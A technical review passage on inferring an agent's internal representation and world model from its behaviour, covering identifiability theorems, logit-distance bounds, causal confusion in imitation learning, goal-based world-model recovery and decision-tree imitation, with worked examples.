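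Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real networks approach this result using the mean canonical correlation. This is the average correlation between the best-matching linear combinations of two sets of features. It equals 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if the two are unrelated. In a simulation with two features and 18 classes, two networks with different random starting weights reached almost perfect agreement after about 4,000 training steps.

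They also compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces, so it has enough actions for the theorem. The last layers, which feed the softmax, were more alike across the four models than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although the theorem does not strictly apply because the models differ in their predictions and in their number of features.

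### When nearly equal probabilities are not enough

The theorem requires two policies to be exactly equal, but a model fitted to finite data can only approximate the agent's policy. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)) over the agent's own states and actions, where π is the agent's policy and π′ is the model's. With plenty of data, fitting a model by maximising the probability of the recorded actions minimises this divergence.

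Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the divergence between two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while their representations are far from linearly related. For example, an agent's action vectors could be arranged like the spokes of a wheel, all of length ρ, with its features in each state pointing most nearly along the spoke of the action it prefers. A second agent could have the same spokes assigned to the actions in a different order, with the features for each cluster of states moved to follow the preferred action's new spoke.

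The two agents then prefer the same action everywhere but differ in their second choices, which depend on the neighbouring spokes. As the spokes get longer, both agents take their preferred action almost every time, so their second choices hardly affect the divergence, but the features don't change. In a simulation, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

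The evidence about the representation is therefore in the probabilities of actions that the agent hardly ever takes. A corollary is that if each input in the data has only one label, as when an observer clones a deterministic agent, two models can both fit the data almost perfectly and still have representations that no linear map connects.

Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier with two features twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations was only 0.55, so equally good models can have different representations. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is too large for their predicted probabilities to count as nearly equal.

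Other measures of closeness do limit how much the representations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues constructed one by rescaling two models' log-ratios and measuring how much the gap between them varies across inputs and across labels. If this distance is ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of features. With two features, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

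Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler measure. In each state, take the log-probability of every action and subtract the average over actions. The logit distance d compares the two resulting lists by squaring their differences, summing over actions, averaging over states and taking the square root. The mean canonical correlation between the two representations is then at least

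1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the agent's centred log-probabilities in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. With M = 2, μ = 1 and d = 0.1, for example, the correlation is at least 0.995.

A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if neither model gives any action a probability below some τ, and even then the guarantee is weak:

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL.

For τ = 0.01, the factor multiplying the divergence is about 8,500, so a divergence of 0.001 still allows d² to be as large as 8.5. In the example above, this would guarantee nothing about the correlation.

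Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate teacher networks, either by reducing the KL divergence or by reducing differences in logits. On a synthetic task, both kinds of student matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On bird pictures, a linear probe barely beat chance at reading attributes such as crest colour from the features of the KL students, but did much better with the logit students.

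On both tasks, the KL students also ended up with a larger KL divergence from the teacher than the other students did. Part of their disadvantage may therefore come from less successful training rather than from what the divergence fails to measure.

These results are much more useful to an auditor who can query a network for its exact probabilities than to an observer who sees only a driver's choices. If an action occurs once in a thousand visits to a state, the observer needs around 100,000 visits to that state, or to states they are willing to treat as the same, to estimate the action's probability to within about 10%.

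### Inner layers

The softmax theorem applies only to a network's last layer, but the quantities an observer cares about may be in an earlier layer. For the junction car, the last layer might contain x − y, while an earlier one contains the two distances separately.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treats as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to a simple class of transformations. It is structurally identifiable if every run also recovers some true hidden quantity behind the data. For an observer of an agent, that quantity would be the agent's own φ. If ten fitted models agree, that is evidence of statistical identifiability, but all ten could share the same mistake. For example, they might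 all find x − y because their design favours it.

The main theorem extends statistical identifiability to inner layers. It assumes that training determines the network's outputs and that the part of the network from the inner layer to the outputs nearly preserves distances, stretching or shrinking them locally by a factor of at most 1 + L. Two training runs then give the same inner representation up to a rigid transformation, such as a rotation or reflection, plus an error of at most

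c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on L. If L = 0, the error vanishes, but it grows quickly at first. A distortion of 1% gives a square root of 0.14, and a distortion of 10% gives 0.46.

This result applies better to autoencoders than to most policies. An autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input, so its later layers can preserve distances. The later layers of a policy usually discard information. If an inner layer holds x and y but the output depends only on x − y, then (4, 2) and (10, 8) are far apart in the inner layer but produce the same output. No value of L then satisfies the condition, and we can't tell from behaviour whether the network kept x and y separate.

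Nelson and colleagues also measured how well pairs of independently trained networks line up, reporting the remaining error as a share of the width of the representation space. For two copies of Pythia, a small language model, the average error was 15% after the best rigid transformation and 13% after the best linear map. For two image classifiers, the errors were 21% and 18%.

These alignments use data from both networks. Independent component analysis works on each network separately, rotating the axes to make the features as statistically independent as possible. In principle, this leaves only the order and signs of the features undetermined. The best rigid transformation aligned networks better than reordering features and changing their signs did, and in practice independent component analysis achieved between 25% and 59% of that improvement. It makes networks easier to compare, but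 the independent axes may not be the ones an agent uses in its decisions.

### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

An observer often wants to recover an agent's representation to predict what the agent will do when conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives the limits of such predictions for agents that plan. Such an agent has an internal causal model of its environment and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The paper assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watches the agent.

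They also give the observer the utility and the distribution of results for every decision, including decisions the agent would normally avoid. Such data can come from an agent that explores before it settles on a policy, but not from one that has always acted deterministically.

In their example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and it depends on both the treatment and blood pressure Z, which is either 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Some patients now start taking a second drug that sets Z to 1, and the system knows this. The table gives the outcomes under treatments 0 and 1, in that order, for two internal models the system might have.

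| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes, both models | Outcomes with Z set to 1, model A | Outcomes with Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, and under both the system prefers treatment 1 for its usual patients. For patients on the second drug, a system with model A would stay with treatment 1, while one with model B would switch to treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already 1, but disagree about the other three types, which nobody has seen with a blood pressure of 1.

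The bound in the paper's first theorem comes from considering the worst case for these unseen patients. Let Z be set to some value z, and compare a decision d with an alternative d*. In the worst case for d, it fails for every patient who would not normally have Z = z, so its average outcome is P_d(Y = 1, Z = z), the share of patients seen both to have Z = z and to do well under d. In the best case for d*, it succeeds for all the patients who would not normally have Z = z, so its average outcome is 1 − P_d*(Y = 0, Z = z). The agent is certain to prefer d if the first number is larger than the second, that is, if

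P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) + P_d*(Y = 0, Z = z) − 1 > 0.

This is the version for an agent that observes nothing about the individual patient before deciding. The full theorem also covers agents that do.

For treatment 1 over treatment 0, the left-hand side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Neither is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The behaviour does slightly narrow the possible range of the system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage, from between −1 and 1 without any data to between −0.4 and 0.8.

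The condition is hard to meet. If the decision doesn't affect Z, each of the two probabilities is at most P(Z = z), so their sum can exceed 1 only if Z = z in more than half of the usual cases. Suppose Z = z for 90% of patients, and among them d succeeds for 80% while d* fails for 60%. The left-hand side is then 0.72 + 0.54 − 1 = 0.26, so the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose d*. An observer may therefore be able to predict the agent's behaviour after a modest change to a familiar environment, but not after a large one.

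The bound is also exact. Whenever no decision passes the test, there are internal models that fit all the data but favour different decisions, so a better analysis of the same data would not help.

If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice from the agent's past behaviour. Knowing how common each value of Z has become helps somewhat. For a new population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, compared with 40% before, Bellot and colleagues find that the agent values treatment 1 at most 0.55 less than treatment 0 for patients with Z = 1, so it could still choose either treatment.

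Some beliefs cannot be recovered from behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes its decision is fair, in the sense that a person would have had the same expected outcome if they had belonged to a different group. If 70% of the people in one group do well under the decision, the agent might believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this figure by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. Whatever the percentage, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero, so behaviour alone cannot show that an agent believes its decision is unfair.

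Weaker assumptions about the agent widen the bounds. If the system's beliefs can differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability given to any event), the figures of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues a stand-in for the intended outcome, and the observer knows only that the stand-in is met in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well, the original figures fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known link between the stand-in and the intended outcome, both fall to −1 and the data are useless.

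This applies to agents that replan when they learn of a change. A fixed policy that receives no information about the second drug will keep choosing treatment 1, which makes it easier to predict but may harm the patients. Observing a replanning agent in several environments tightens the bounds. If the medical system were also grounded in a trial where researchers set blood pressure to 1 and tried both treatments, its choice for patients on the second drug would follow directly from the trial's results.

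## Choosing data that separate rival representations

Two representations can predict different behaviour in some states and still fit the same records equally well if the agent never encountered those states. More records of the same kind don't help. The observer needs records on which the two representations predict different behaviour, and can get them by changing the agent's situation or by using existing variation, such as different goals, tasks or demonstrators.

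### Features that vary together

Suppose an engineer clones a driver's behaviour from camera images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts several time steps, so the light is on in most images where the driver is braking, and it predicts the driver's action well. The cloned policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A policy cloned from the same images with the dashboard masked also fits the demonstrations well, and it drives well.

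*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes a correlate of the demonstrator's action for its cause. Such correlates are common in sequential behaviour because the previous state and action influence everything in the current state, including quantities that the demonstrator ignores. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, an imitator may learn to brake when the light is on. Once the imitator is driving, the light depends on the imitator's own last action instead of the demonstrator's, and the learned correlation no longer holds.

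The paper tests this on five tasks: driving a car up a steep hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. Some imitators received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this was a symbol printed on the screen. The other imitators received random noise in its place or the plain game image. All the imitators predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they played worse than the others even though they predicted the demonstrator better.

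The same thing happens without an artificial input. In a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite, imitators that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than imitators that did not. But they drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied a lot.

A fitted model that relies on the brake light still passes a test on held-out demonstrations, because those demonstrations contain the same correlations as the training data.

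### Searching for the causes by intervention

The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* has two stages. The first trains a policy for every possible set of relevant variables at once. Let G be a list of zeros and ones, one for each state variable, where 1 means that the policy may use the variable. A single network f computes

π_G(s) = f(s ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the network sees zeros in place of the excluded variables. It also receives G itself, which lets it tell an excluded variable from one whose value happens to be zero. During training, the researchers draw a new G at random for each example. With n variables, the network ends up holding 2ⁿ policies.

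The second stage finds out which of these policies uses the right variables. If the demonstrator is available, the researchers run a mixture of the policies to collect new states and compute a disagreement score for each one:

D(s) = E_G[ KL( π_G(s) ‖ π_mix(s) ) ].

Each state's score is the average KL divergence between the individual policies and their mixture, which is large where policies that rely on different variables recommend different actions. The researchers ask the demonstrator what to do in the states with the highest scores, then choose the set of variables, G, whose policy best predicts the answers. If the demonstrator is not available, they run the policies in the environment and choose the G whose policy earns the highest total reward.

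With 30 variables there are about a billion possible sets, so the search can't try them all. It fits a linear regression that gives each variable a weight for its contribution to the score, and it tries sets with highly weighted variables more often.

On the hill and hopping tasks, both versions found the correct variables, and the version based on rewards needed only tens of trial runs. The version based on questions beat DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the demonstrator about states the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to match it on the hill task and tens of thousands on the hopping task. In the Atari games, trial runs again removed much or all of the damage from the extra symbol, but asking the demonstrator did not help. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the demonstrator is an imperfect guide to earning rewards.

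Of the two versions, only the one that asks the demonstrator for answers gives an observer evidence about the demonstrator. Trial runs show which variables an imitator needs to do well, and a flawed demonstrator may not use those variables. For example, the junction car ignores speed, but an imitator that took speed into account would probably crash less, so a search guided by rewards would tend to include speed.

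The method also needs variables that already separate the causes from the rest. When the researchers rotated the state in the hill task so that each coordinate mixed position, speed and the previous action, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions. For the games, they first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible.

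Later papers have built on this diagnosis but criticised the proposed solution. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the algorithm's complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. The regression reduces this problem for the search, but the network still has to represent every set of features. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that covering the brake light greatly improves the cloned policy. It criticises other methods for assuming that the causal graph is given, and proposes interventions on the initial state.

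*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden variable that affects both the braking and the light. If an observer's record doesn't contain the hazard, excluding the light would remove a false cause without revealing the true one.

Causal confusion also affects attempts to infer what people want. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a learner inferred a reward function from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The learner still misidentified the causes of reward after many comparisons.

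### Two states to stage at the junction

Suppose an observer has recorded the junction car on a road where everybody drives at 5 metres per second. The car always gives way when the rival is nearer, but it might be comparing either distances or arrival times. The nearer vehicle arrives first when speeds are equal, so every record fits both explanations.

The observer can separate them by staging two states that differ only in the rival's speed:

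| | Car | Rival | Arrival times | If the car compares distances | If the car compares arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rival | 15 m away at 5 m/s | 20 m away at 5 m/s | 3 s and 4 s | It drives on | It drives on |
| Fast rival | 15 m away at 5 m/s | 20 m away at 10 m/s | 3 s and 2 s | It drives on | It gives way |

The explanations make different predictions only for the fast rival, but the slow rival is a useful control. If the observer staged only the fast rival and the car gave way, the car might be following a rule such as giving way to anything within 25 metres, which would make it give way to the slow rival too. If the car gives way to one rival but not the other, the rival's speed must have made the difference.

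If the car drives on in both states, it does not compare arrival times. It might still use speed in another way, for example by giving way to any rival faster than 15 metres per second. Ruling that out would take another pair of states.

The test still works if the car's actions are slightly random. Suppose the car takes the action its rule prescribes with probability 0.95 and the other action with probability 0.05. One observation with the fast rival then changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 19, and two observations that agree change them by a factor of 361. A thousand more records from the road where everybody drives at the same speed would not change the odds. For these two candidate policies, weighted equally, the disagreement score is 0 for the slow rival and about 0.49 for the fast one, out of a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69.

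Before staging a test, an observer should check that the candidate representations predict different behaviour in at least one state. The deterministic rules based on x − y and x/y, for example, always predict the same behaviour. If the state that separates the candidates would be dangerous, as it may be for a human driver, the observer can use a simulator or search existing records for pairs of states that differ in the way the test requires.

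### Varying the agent's goals

If an agent accepts instructions, the observer can also vary its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate an environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices between goals. This method derives a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goals, whereas planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model.

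The agent need not be optimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or in the next step, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent must also see the full state and act deterministically. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and constant transition probabilities.

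The robot in the row of four squares can serve as an example, if it now sees which square it is in. The observer wants to know the probability P that the robot reaches square three when it moves east from square two. The true value is 0.9. The observer gives the robot an either-or goal with two ways to succeed:

- The robot first moves east. Then, over ten attempts to move east from square two, it reaches square three at most k times.
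- The robot first moves west. Then, over ten such attempts, it reaches square three more than k times.

The robot can always return to square two for another attempt, so its chances depend only on P and k. Its first move doesn't affect them, but it commits the robot to one of the two options and so tells the observer which one the robot is pursuing. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution:

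| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | West |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | West |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | East |

As the observer raises k from 0 to 10, an optimal robot switches from west to east at k = 9, which is the median number of successes. Dividing 9 by the 10 attempts gives an estimate of 0.9. The observer then repeats the procedure for every other combination of state, action and next state.

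A less competent robot may switch at a different point. If δ = 0.5, the robot needs only half the best possible chance of success. At k = 9 it could still move west, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. It would then switch at k = 10, and the observer would estimate P as 1. In general, the error is at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

A goal with m attempts has depth n = 2m + 1. With 100 attempts, P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.18/180), or about 0.03. Because the goal is long, the bound is still only about 0.09 when the robot achieves just a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9).

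Rare events are harder to recover. With 100 attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.001, the bound is about 0.003, three times P. An agent can be competent without having learned such a small probability accurately, but an auditor may care most about rare events, such as a crash.

The method fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. To reach square three in the next step as often as possible, the robot only needs to know that moving east is more likely to work than moving west. Richens and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for such goals is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

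The experiments tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random behaviour of varying length. Every agent did as badly as possible on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. This suggests that the method depends more on good average performance than on a guarantee for every goal, but the environment was small and fully observable.

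### The environment's dynamics and the agent's beliefs

Richens and colleagues stress that their method recovers the environment's actual dynamics, not the subjective model the agent uses to choose actions. Their theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct those dynamics, but it does not show that the agent plans with a model, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The method can also miss knowledge that the agent has but uses badly, which a probe of its internal activity might find.

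Suppose the robot wrongly believes that its moves succeed with probability 0.6. It would switch from west to east at k = 6, where its real chance of success is about 0.01 if it moves east and 0.99 if it moves west. The robot is almost as incompetent as possible at this goal, so the error bound is too wide to be useful. An observer who assumed that the robot was competent would wrongly conclude that the environment has P = 0.6.

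If the observer instead assumes that the robot does well by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is true, the same calculation from the same observation gives the robot's belief of 0.6. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem still holds under this assumption. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so the observer can no longer treat the model's existence as a finding.

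Either way, the observer supplies the states. The result is a table of probabilities for four squares because the observer asked about four squares, and it doesn't show whether the robot itself divides the row that way.

### Random choices, hidden states and limited queries

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between two incompatible goals always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, so at δ = 0.5 its choices may contain no information. For m attempts, the new error bound is

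√(2P(1−P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1−δ)/(1−2δ) ).

With 100 attempts, P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for a deterministic agent.

The extended theorem also covers agents that see only part of the state, even in an environment where every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts without knowing where it is. Only the first move, which depends on P, requires knowledge. The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead of true states, and it might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly. We can therefore learn little from it about how an agent keeps track of hidden states in ordinary tasks.

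Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work. In the original method, the either-or goal for ten attempts covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. The new goals have only two options, such as succeeding r times in a row or failing once. With P = 0.9, an optimal robot prefers 21 successes in a row (probability 0.109) to a single failure (0.1), but prefers the failure to 22 successes in a row (0.098). The observer can conclude from this switch alone that P lies between 0.897 and 0.901.

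In practice, an observer may see only a few actions from an agent that varies its choices. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) poses this case as an open problem for an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which the observer changes the environment and keeps the goal fixed. For example, suppose treatment A can cure only patients with a hidden condition, and treatment B only patients without it. The observer sets the share α of patients who have the condition, tells the agent, and raises α until the agent switches from B to A. A switch at α = 0.25 implies that the agent treats A as three times as effective as B among the patients each can help, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

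The theorem assumes unlimited exact queries of the policy. Levine asks how many experiments the observer needs if each one returns a single sampled action, and how that number depends on the agent's competence. Inferring the agent's preference is hardest near the switch, because the two treatments are almost equally good there and a slightly imperfect agent can choose either with little loss. If it chooses A with probability 0.52, the observer needs about 2,500 repetitions to be reasonably sure that it favours A.

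### Many tasks at once

An agent that answers several questions about the same situation reveals more about its representation than one that answers a single question. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studied agents that receive a series of noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates. In each task, the agent judges which side of a given boundary the point lies on. The boundary is a straight line when D = 2. The agent performs all the tasks at once and gives a probability for each answer.

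Suppose the hidden point consists of the car's distance x and the rival's distance y at the junction, and the agent has averaged enough observations to estimate each with a standard error of 2 metres. When asked whether the car is more than 20 metres away, the agent answers yes with probability 0.84. For a normal distribution, this puts its estimate of x one standard error above 20 metres, at 22 metres. When asked whether the car is farther away than the rival, it answers yes with probability 0.5, so its estimate of y must also be 22 metres.

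The general formula does the same for any number of tasks. Let each row of the matrix C be the unit vector at right angles to one boundary, let b list the positions of the boundaries, and let p list the agent's answers. The agent's estimate of the hidden point is

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ( (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p) + b ),

where σ is the noise in one observation, t is the number of observations and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard errors. The formula requires at least D tasks whose boundaries face in D independent directions. If every task asked how much farther away the car is than the rival, the observer could recover x − y but not the two distances.

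This argument requires noise. Without it, an ideal agent would answer every question with 0 or 1, and the observer would learn which side of each boundary the point is on but not how far away it is. Graded choices reveal more than deterministic ones for the same reason.

The observer knows the tasks, so no unknown linear map remains, unlike in the softmax theorem. However, the formula gives only what an ideal agent must be able to work out from its representation, and the agent may also store other things.

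Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on such tasks with two coordinates (D = 2). They then fitted a linear decoder to recover the hidden point from the network's activity, using three quarters of the plane. On the remaining quarter, the decoder explained about 96% of the variance. With more coordinates, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than coordinates. Decoding from transformers, the type of network used in language models, became almost perfect as soon as there were as many tasks as coordinates, while recurrent networks improved more gradually.

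Most units in these networks responded to both coordinates, so an observer examining them individually could have missed this structure. According to the paper, networks that switch between tasks, performing one at a time, typically do not develop it.

### When nobody recorded the actions

Videos of people and robots are plentiful, but they rarely come with a record of the actions. Šošić and colleagues inferred the missing actions, assuming that the observer knows how each action moves the system. Schur asks what an observer can learn without that knowledge in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026).

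Schur gives the example of a video of a television that changes channel in 30% of minutes. The set may be broken and have a 30% chance of switching by itself each minute, or a viewer outside the picture may be using a remote control that always works and pressing the button in 30% of minutes. Schur proved that the behaviour of a single demonstrator cannot, in general, distinguish between such explanations.

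Several demonstrators can, if the observer knows who produced each record. Write e for the demonstrator, s for the current state and s′ for the next one. Then

p(s′|s,e) = Σₐ p(s′|s,a) πₑ(a|s).

Actions have the same effects, p(s′|s,a), for all viewers, and only the policies πₑ differ. So if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, viewers' actions must cause some of the changes.

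The equation still has many solutions, so Schur chooses the one in which the effects of the actions are as similar as the data allow. Suppose the channel changes 90% of the time when a viewer presses a button and 10% of the time when they don't. If one viewer always presses and another never does, their channels change 90% and 10% of the time, and the method recovers both effects. But if the viewers press in 75% and 25% of minutes, their channels change 70% and 30% of the time. The method would then estimate that one action changes the channel 70% of the time and the other 30%, and that each viewer takes only one of the two actions.

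The theorem rules out this mistake by requiring demonstrators with sufficiently different policies. With two actions, this means that in every state, one demonstrator must always take one action and another must always take the other. There must also be at least as many demonstrators as actions, and the observer must know the number of actions.

A further assumption is that the demonstrator's identity affects the next state only through the action. Drivers filmed in their own cars would probably violate this, because the same pressure on the brake pedal slows a heavy car and a light car differently. The observer might then mistake a difference between cars for a difference in behaviour.

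When the conditions hold, the observer recovers the policies and the effects of the actions, but not the names of the actions. The labels may also be swapped from one state to the next. The observer then couldn't find the action-distribution partition, because the agent might favour opposite actions in two states that both have action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Schur shows that the labels become consistent if the effects of the actions change smoothly from state to state and the effects of different actions never coincide. A few recorded actions are then enough to match the labels to the actions.

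Latent action models learn from unlabelled video. One network infers a latent action from two frames, and another uses that action and the earlier frame to predict the later one. The latent action can improve this prediction by encoding any change between the frames, including changes the agent did not cause. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, tested an earlier model on simulated robots with unrelated videos playing behind them. A linear probe on the model's latent actions could explain up to 79% of the variance in how the background had changed.

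The proposed model first compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, the agent state, and both networks work only with that. The model is also trained to match each agent state to its own frame among nearby frames of the same video, by comparing the state with local patches from anywhere in each frame. The robot's pose helps with this task because it keeps changing, whereas the background and the robot's colour don't help because they look much the same in all the nearby frames.

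On a simulated hopping robot, Xie and colleagues' model recovered the true actions with an error of 1.14, compared with 2.70 for LAOM, the model they built on. Both additions were needed, since the error rose to 3.32 without the frame-matching task and to 3.46 when detailed image features replaced the short list. LAOM did better, with an error of 0.78, when it had 128,000 labelled actions.

Xie and colleagues also adapted an existing model to six sets of videos of real robots, and its error in recovering the robot's hand movements fell on all six. On one widely used set, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.50, compared with 0.28 for training with the true actions. Wrist rotations and gripper commands were still hard to recover, perhaps because they change the picture so little.

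In this work, the agent state is the robot's physical pose, not the representation it uses to make decisions. Applied to a film of the junction, a model like this would ideally recover the car's position and how hard it brakes, and treat the rival as another moving object in the background. But the car's decision depends on the rival's distance, so an observer who kept only the agent state could not explain why the car gave way.

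## Finding which features and variables a policy uses

An observer with suitable records still has to work out which quantities the agent's actions depend on. One way is to build a large set of candidate features and use a decision tree to select among them. Another is to test, for each variable, whether an agent could ignore it and still choose the best action. A third is to train a copy of the policy together with a mask that weights the state variables.

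### Building candidate features and fitting a tree

Bewley and colleagues call their method interpretable imitation learning. The user doesn't need to know which features the agent uses, but has to supply a list of elementary operations from which those features could be built. For their traffic simulator, the list has eight operations:

- get the position of a vehicle or junction
- get the speed of a vehicle
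- find the next junction ahead of a vehicle
- find the next vehicle ahead of a vehicle or junction
- find the next vehicle behind a vehicle or junction
- switch to the point where the other road meets the same junction
- measure the separation between two positions
- subtract one speed or separation from another

The method nests these operations up to a set depth. For the junction car, the distance x takes three levels: find the next junction, get its position, and measure its separation from the car. The rival's distance y takes five, because it also requires switching to the other road and finding the vehicle behind the junction there. Subtracting one distance from the other takes a sixth level, so with a depth limit of five the observer would have x and y but not x − y. The method cannot produce the ratio x/y or the arrival times at any depth, because none of its operations is division.

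The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the operations and the depth limit, and generate every valid feature.
2. Compute all the features for every recorded state, and store them with the action the agent took.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts the action. Each node compares one feature with a threshold, and growth stops when every leaf contains a single action.
4. Prune the tree step by step, which gives a sequence of smaller and smaller trees.
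5. Pick one tree from the sequence. The tree is the estimated readout g′, and the features that appear in it at least once are the estimated representation φ′.

To choose a split, the algorithm measures how mixed the actions at a node are. If P(a) is the share of the node's examples with action a, the impurity of the node is

I = Σₐ Σₐ′ P(a) P(a′) ℓ(a, a′),

where ℓ(a, a′) is the loss for predicting one action when the agent took the other. The impurity is therefore the average loss between two actions drawn at random from the node. The algorithm chooses the feature and threshold that reduce it most, weighting the two new nodes by their size.

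In the traffic simulator, ℓ is the absolute difference between two accelerations. Suppose the five acceleration levels are numbered 1 to 5, and a node holds four examples with the actions 1, 1, 2 and 5. Their shares are ½ for level 1 and ¼ each for levels 2 and 5, so

I = 2 × (½·¼·1 + ½·¼·4 + ¼·¼·3) = 1.625.

The factor of 2 is there because each pair of actions can be drawn in either order. Suppose one feature could separate the 5 from the rest, and another the two 1s from the rest. The table compares the two features under this loss and under the common Gini impurity, which counts every wrong action as equally bad.

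| Split | Impurity with the acceleration loss | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.625 | 0.625 |
| 1, 1, 2 and 5 alone | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1, 1 and 2, 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The tree uses the feature that isolates the 5 when trained with the acceleration loss, and the other feature when trained with the Gini impurity. So the choice of loss can change which features the observer recovers from the same data.

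### The traffic experiment

Bewley and colleagues applied the method to two hand-written controllers, each of which chooses among five accelerations. The first is a decision tree with 39 leaves and six features, so a fitted tree could in principle copy it exactly. The second keeps some of the same logic but considers more nearby vehicles and includes a proportional feedback controller, which no finite tree can reproduce. With a depth limit of six, the eight operations generate 308 features, including the six that the first controller uses. After evening out how often each action appeared, the researchers had 125,000 training examples from five track layouts.

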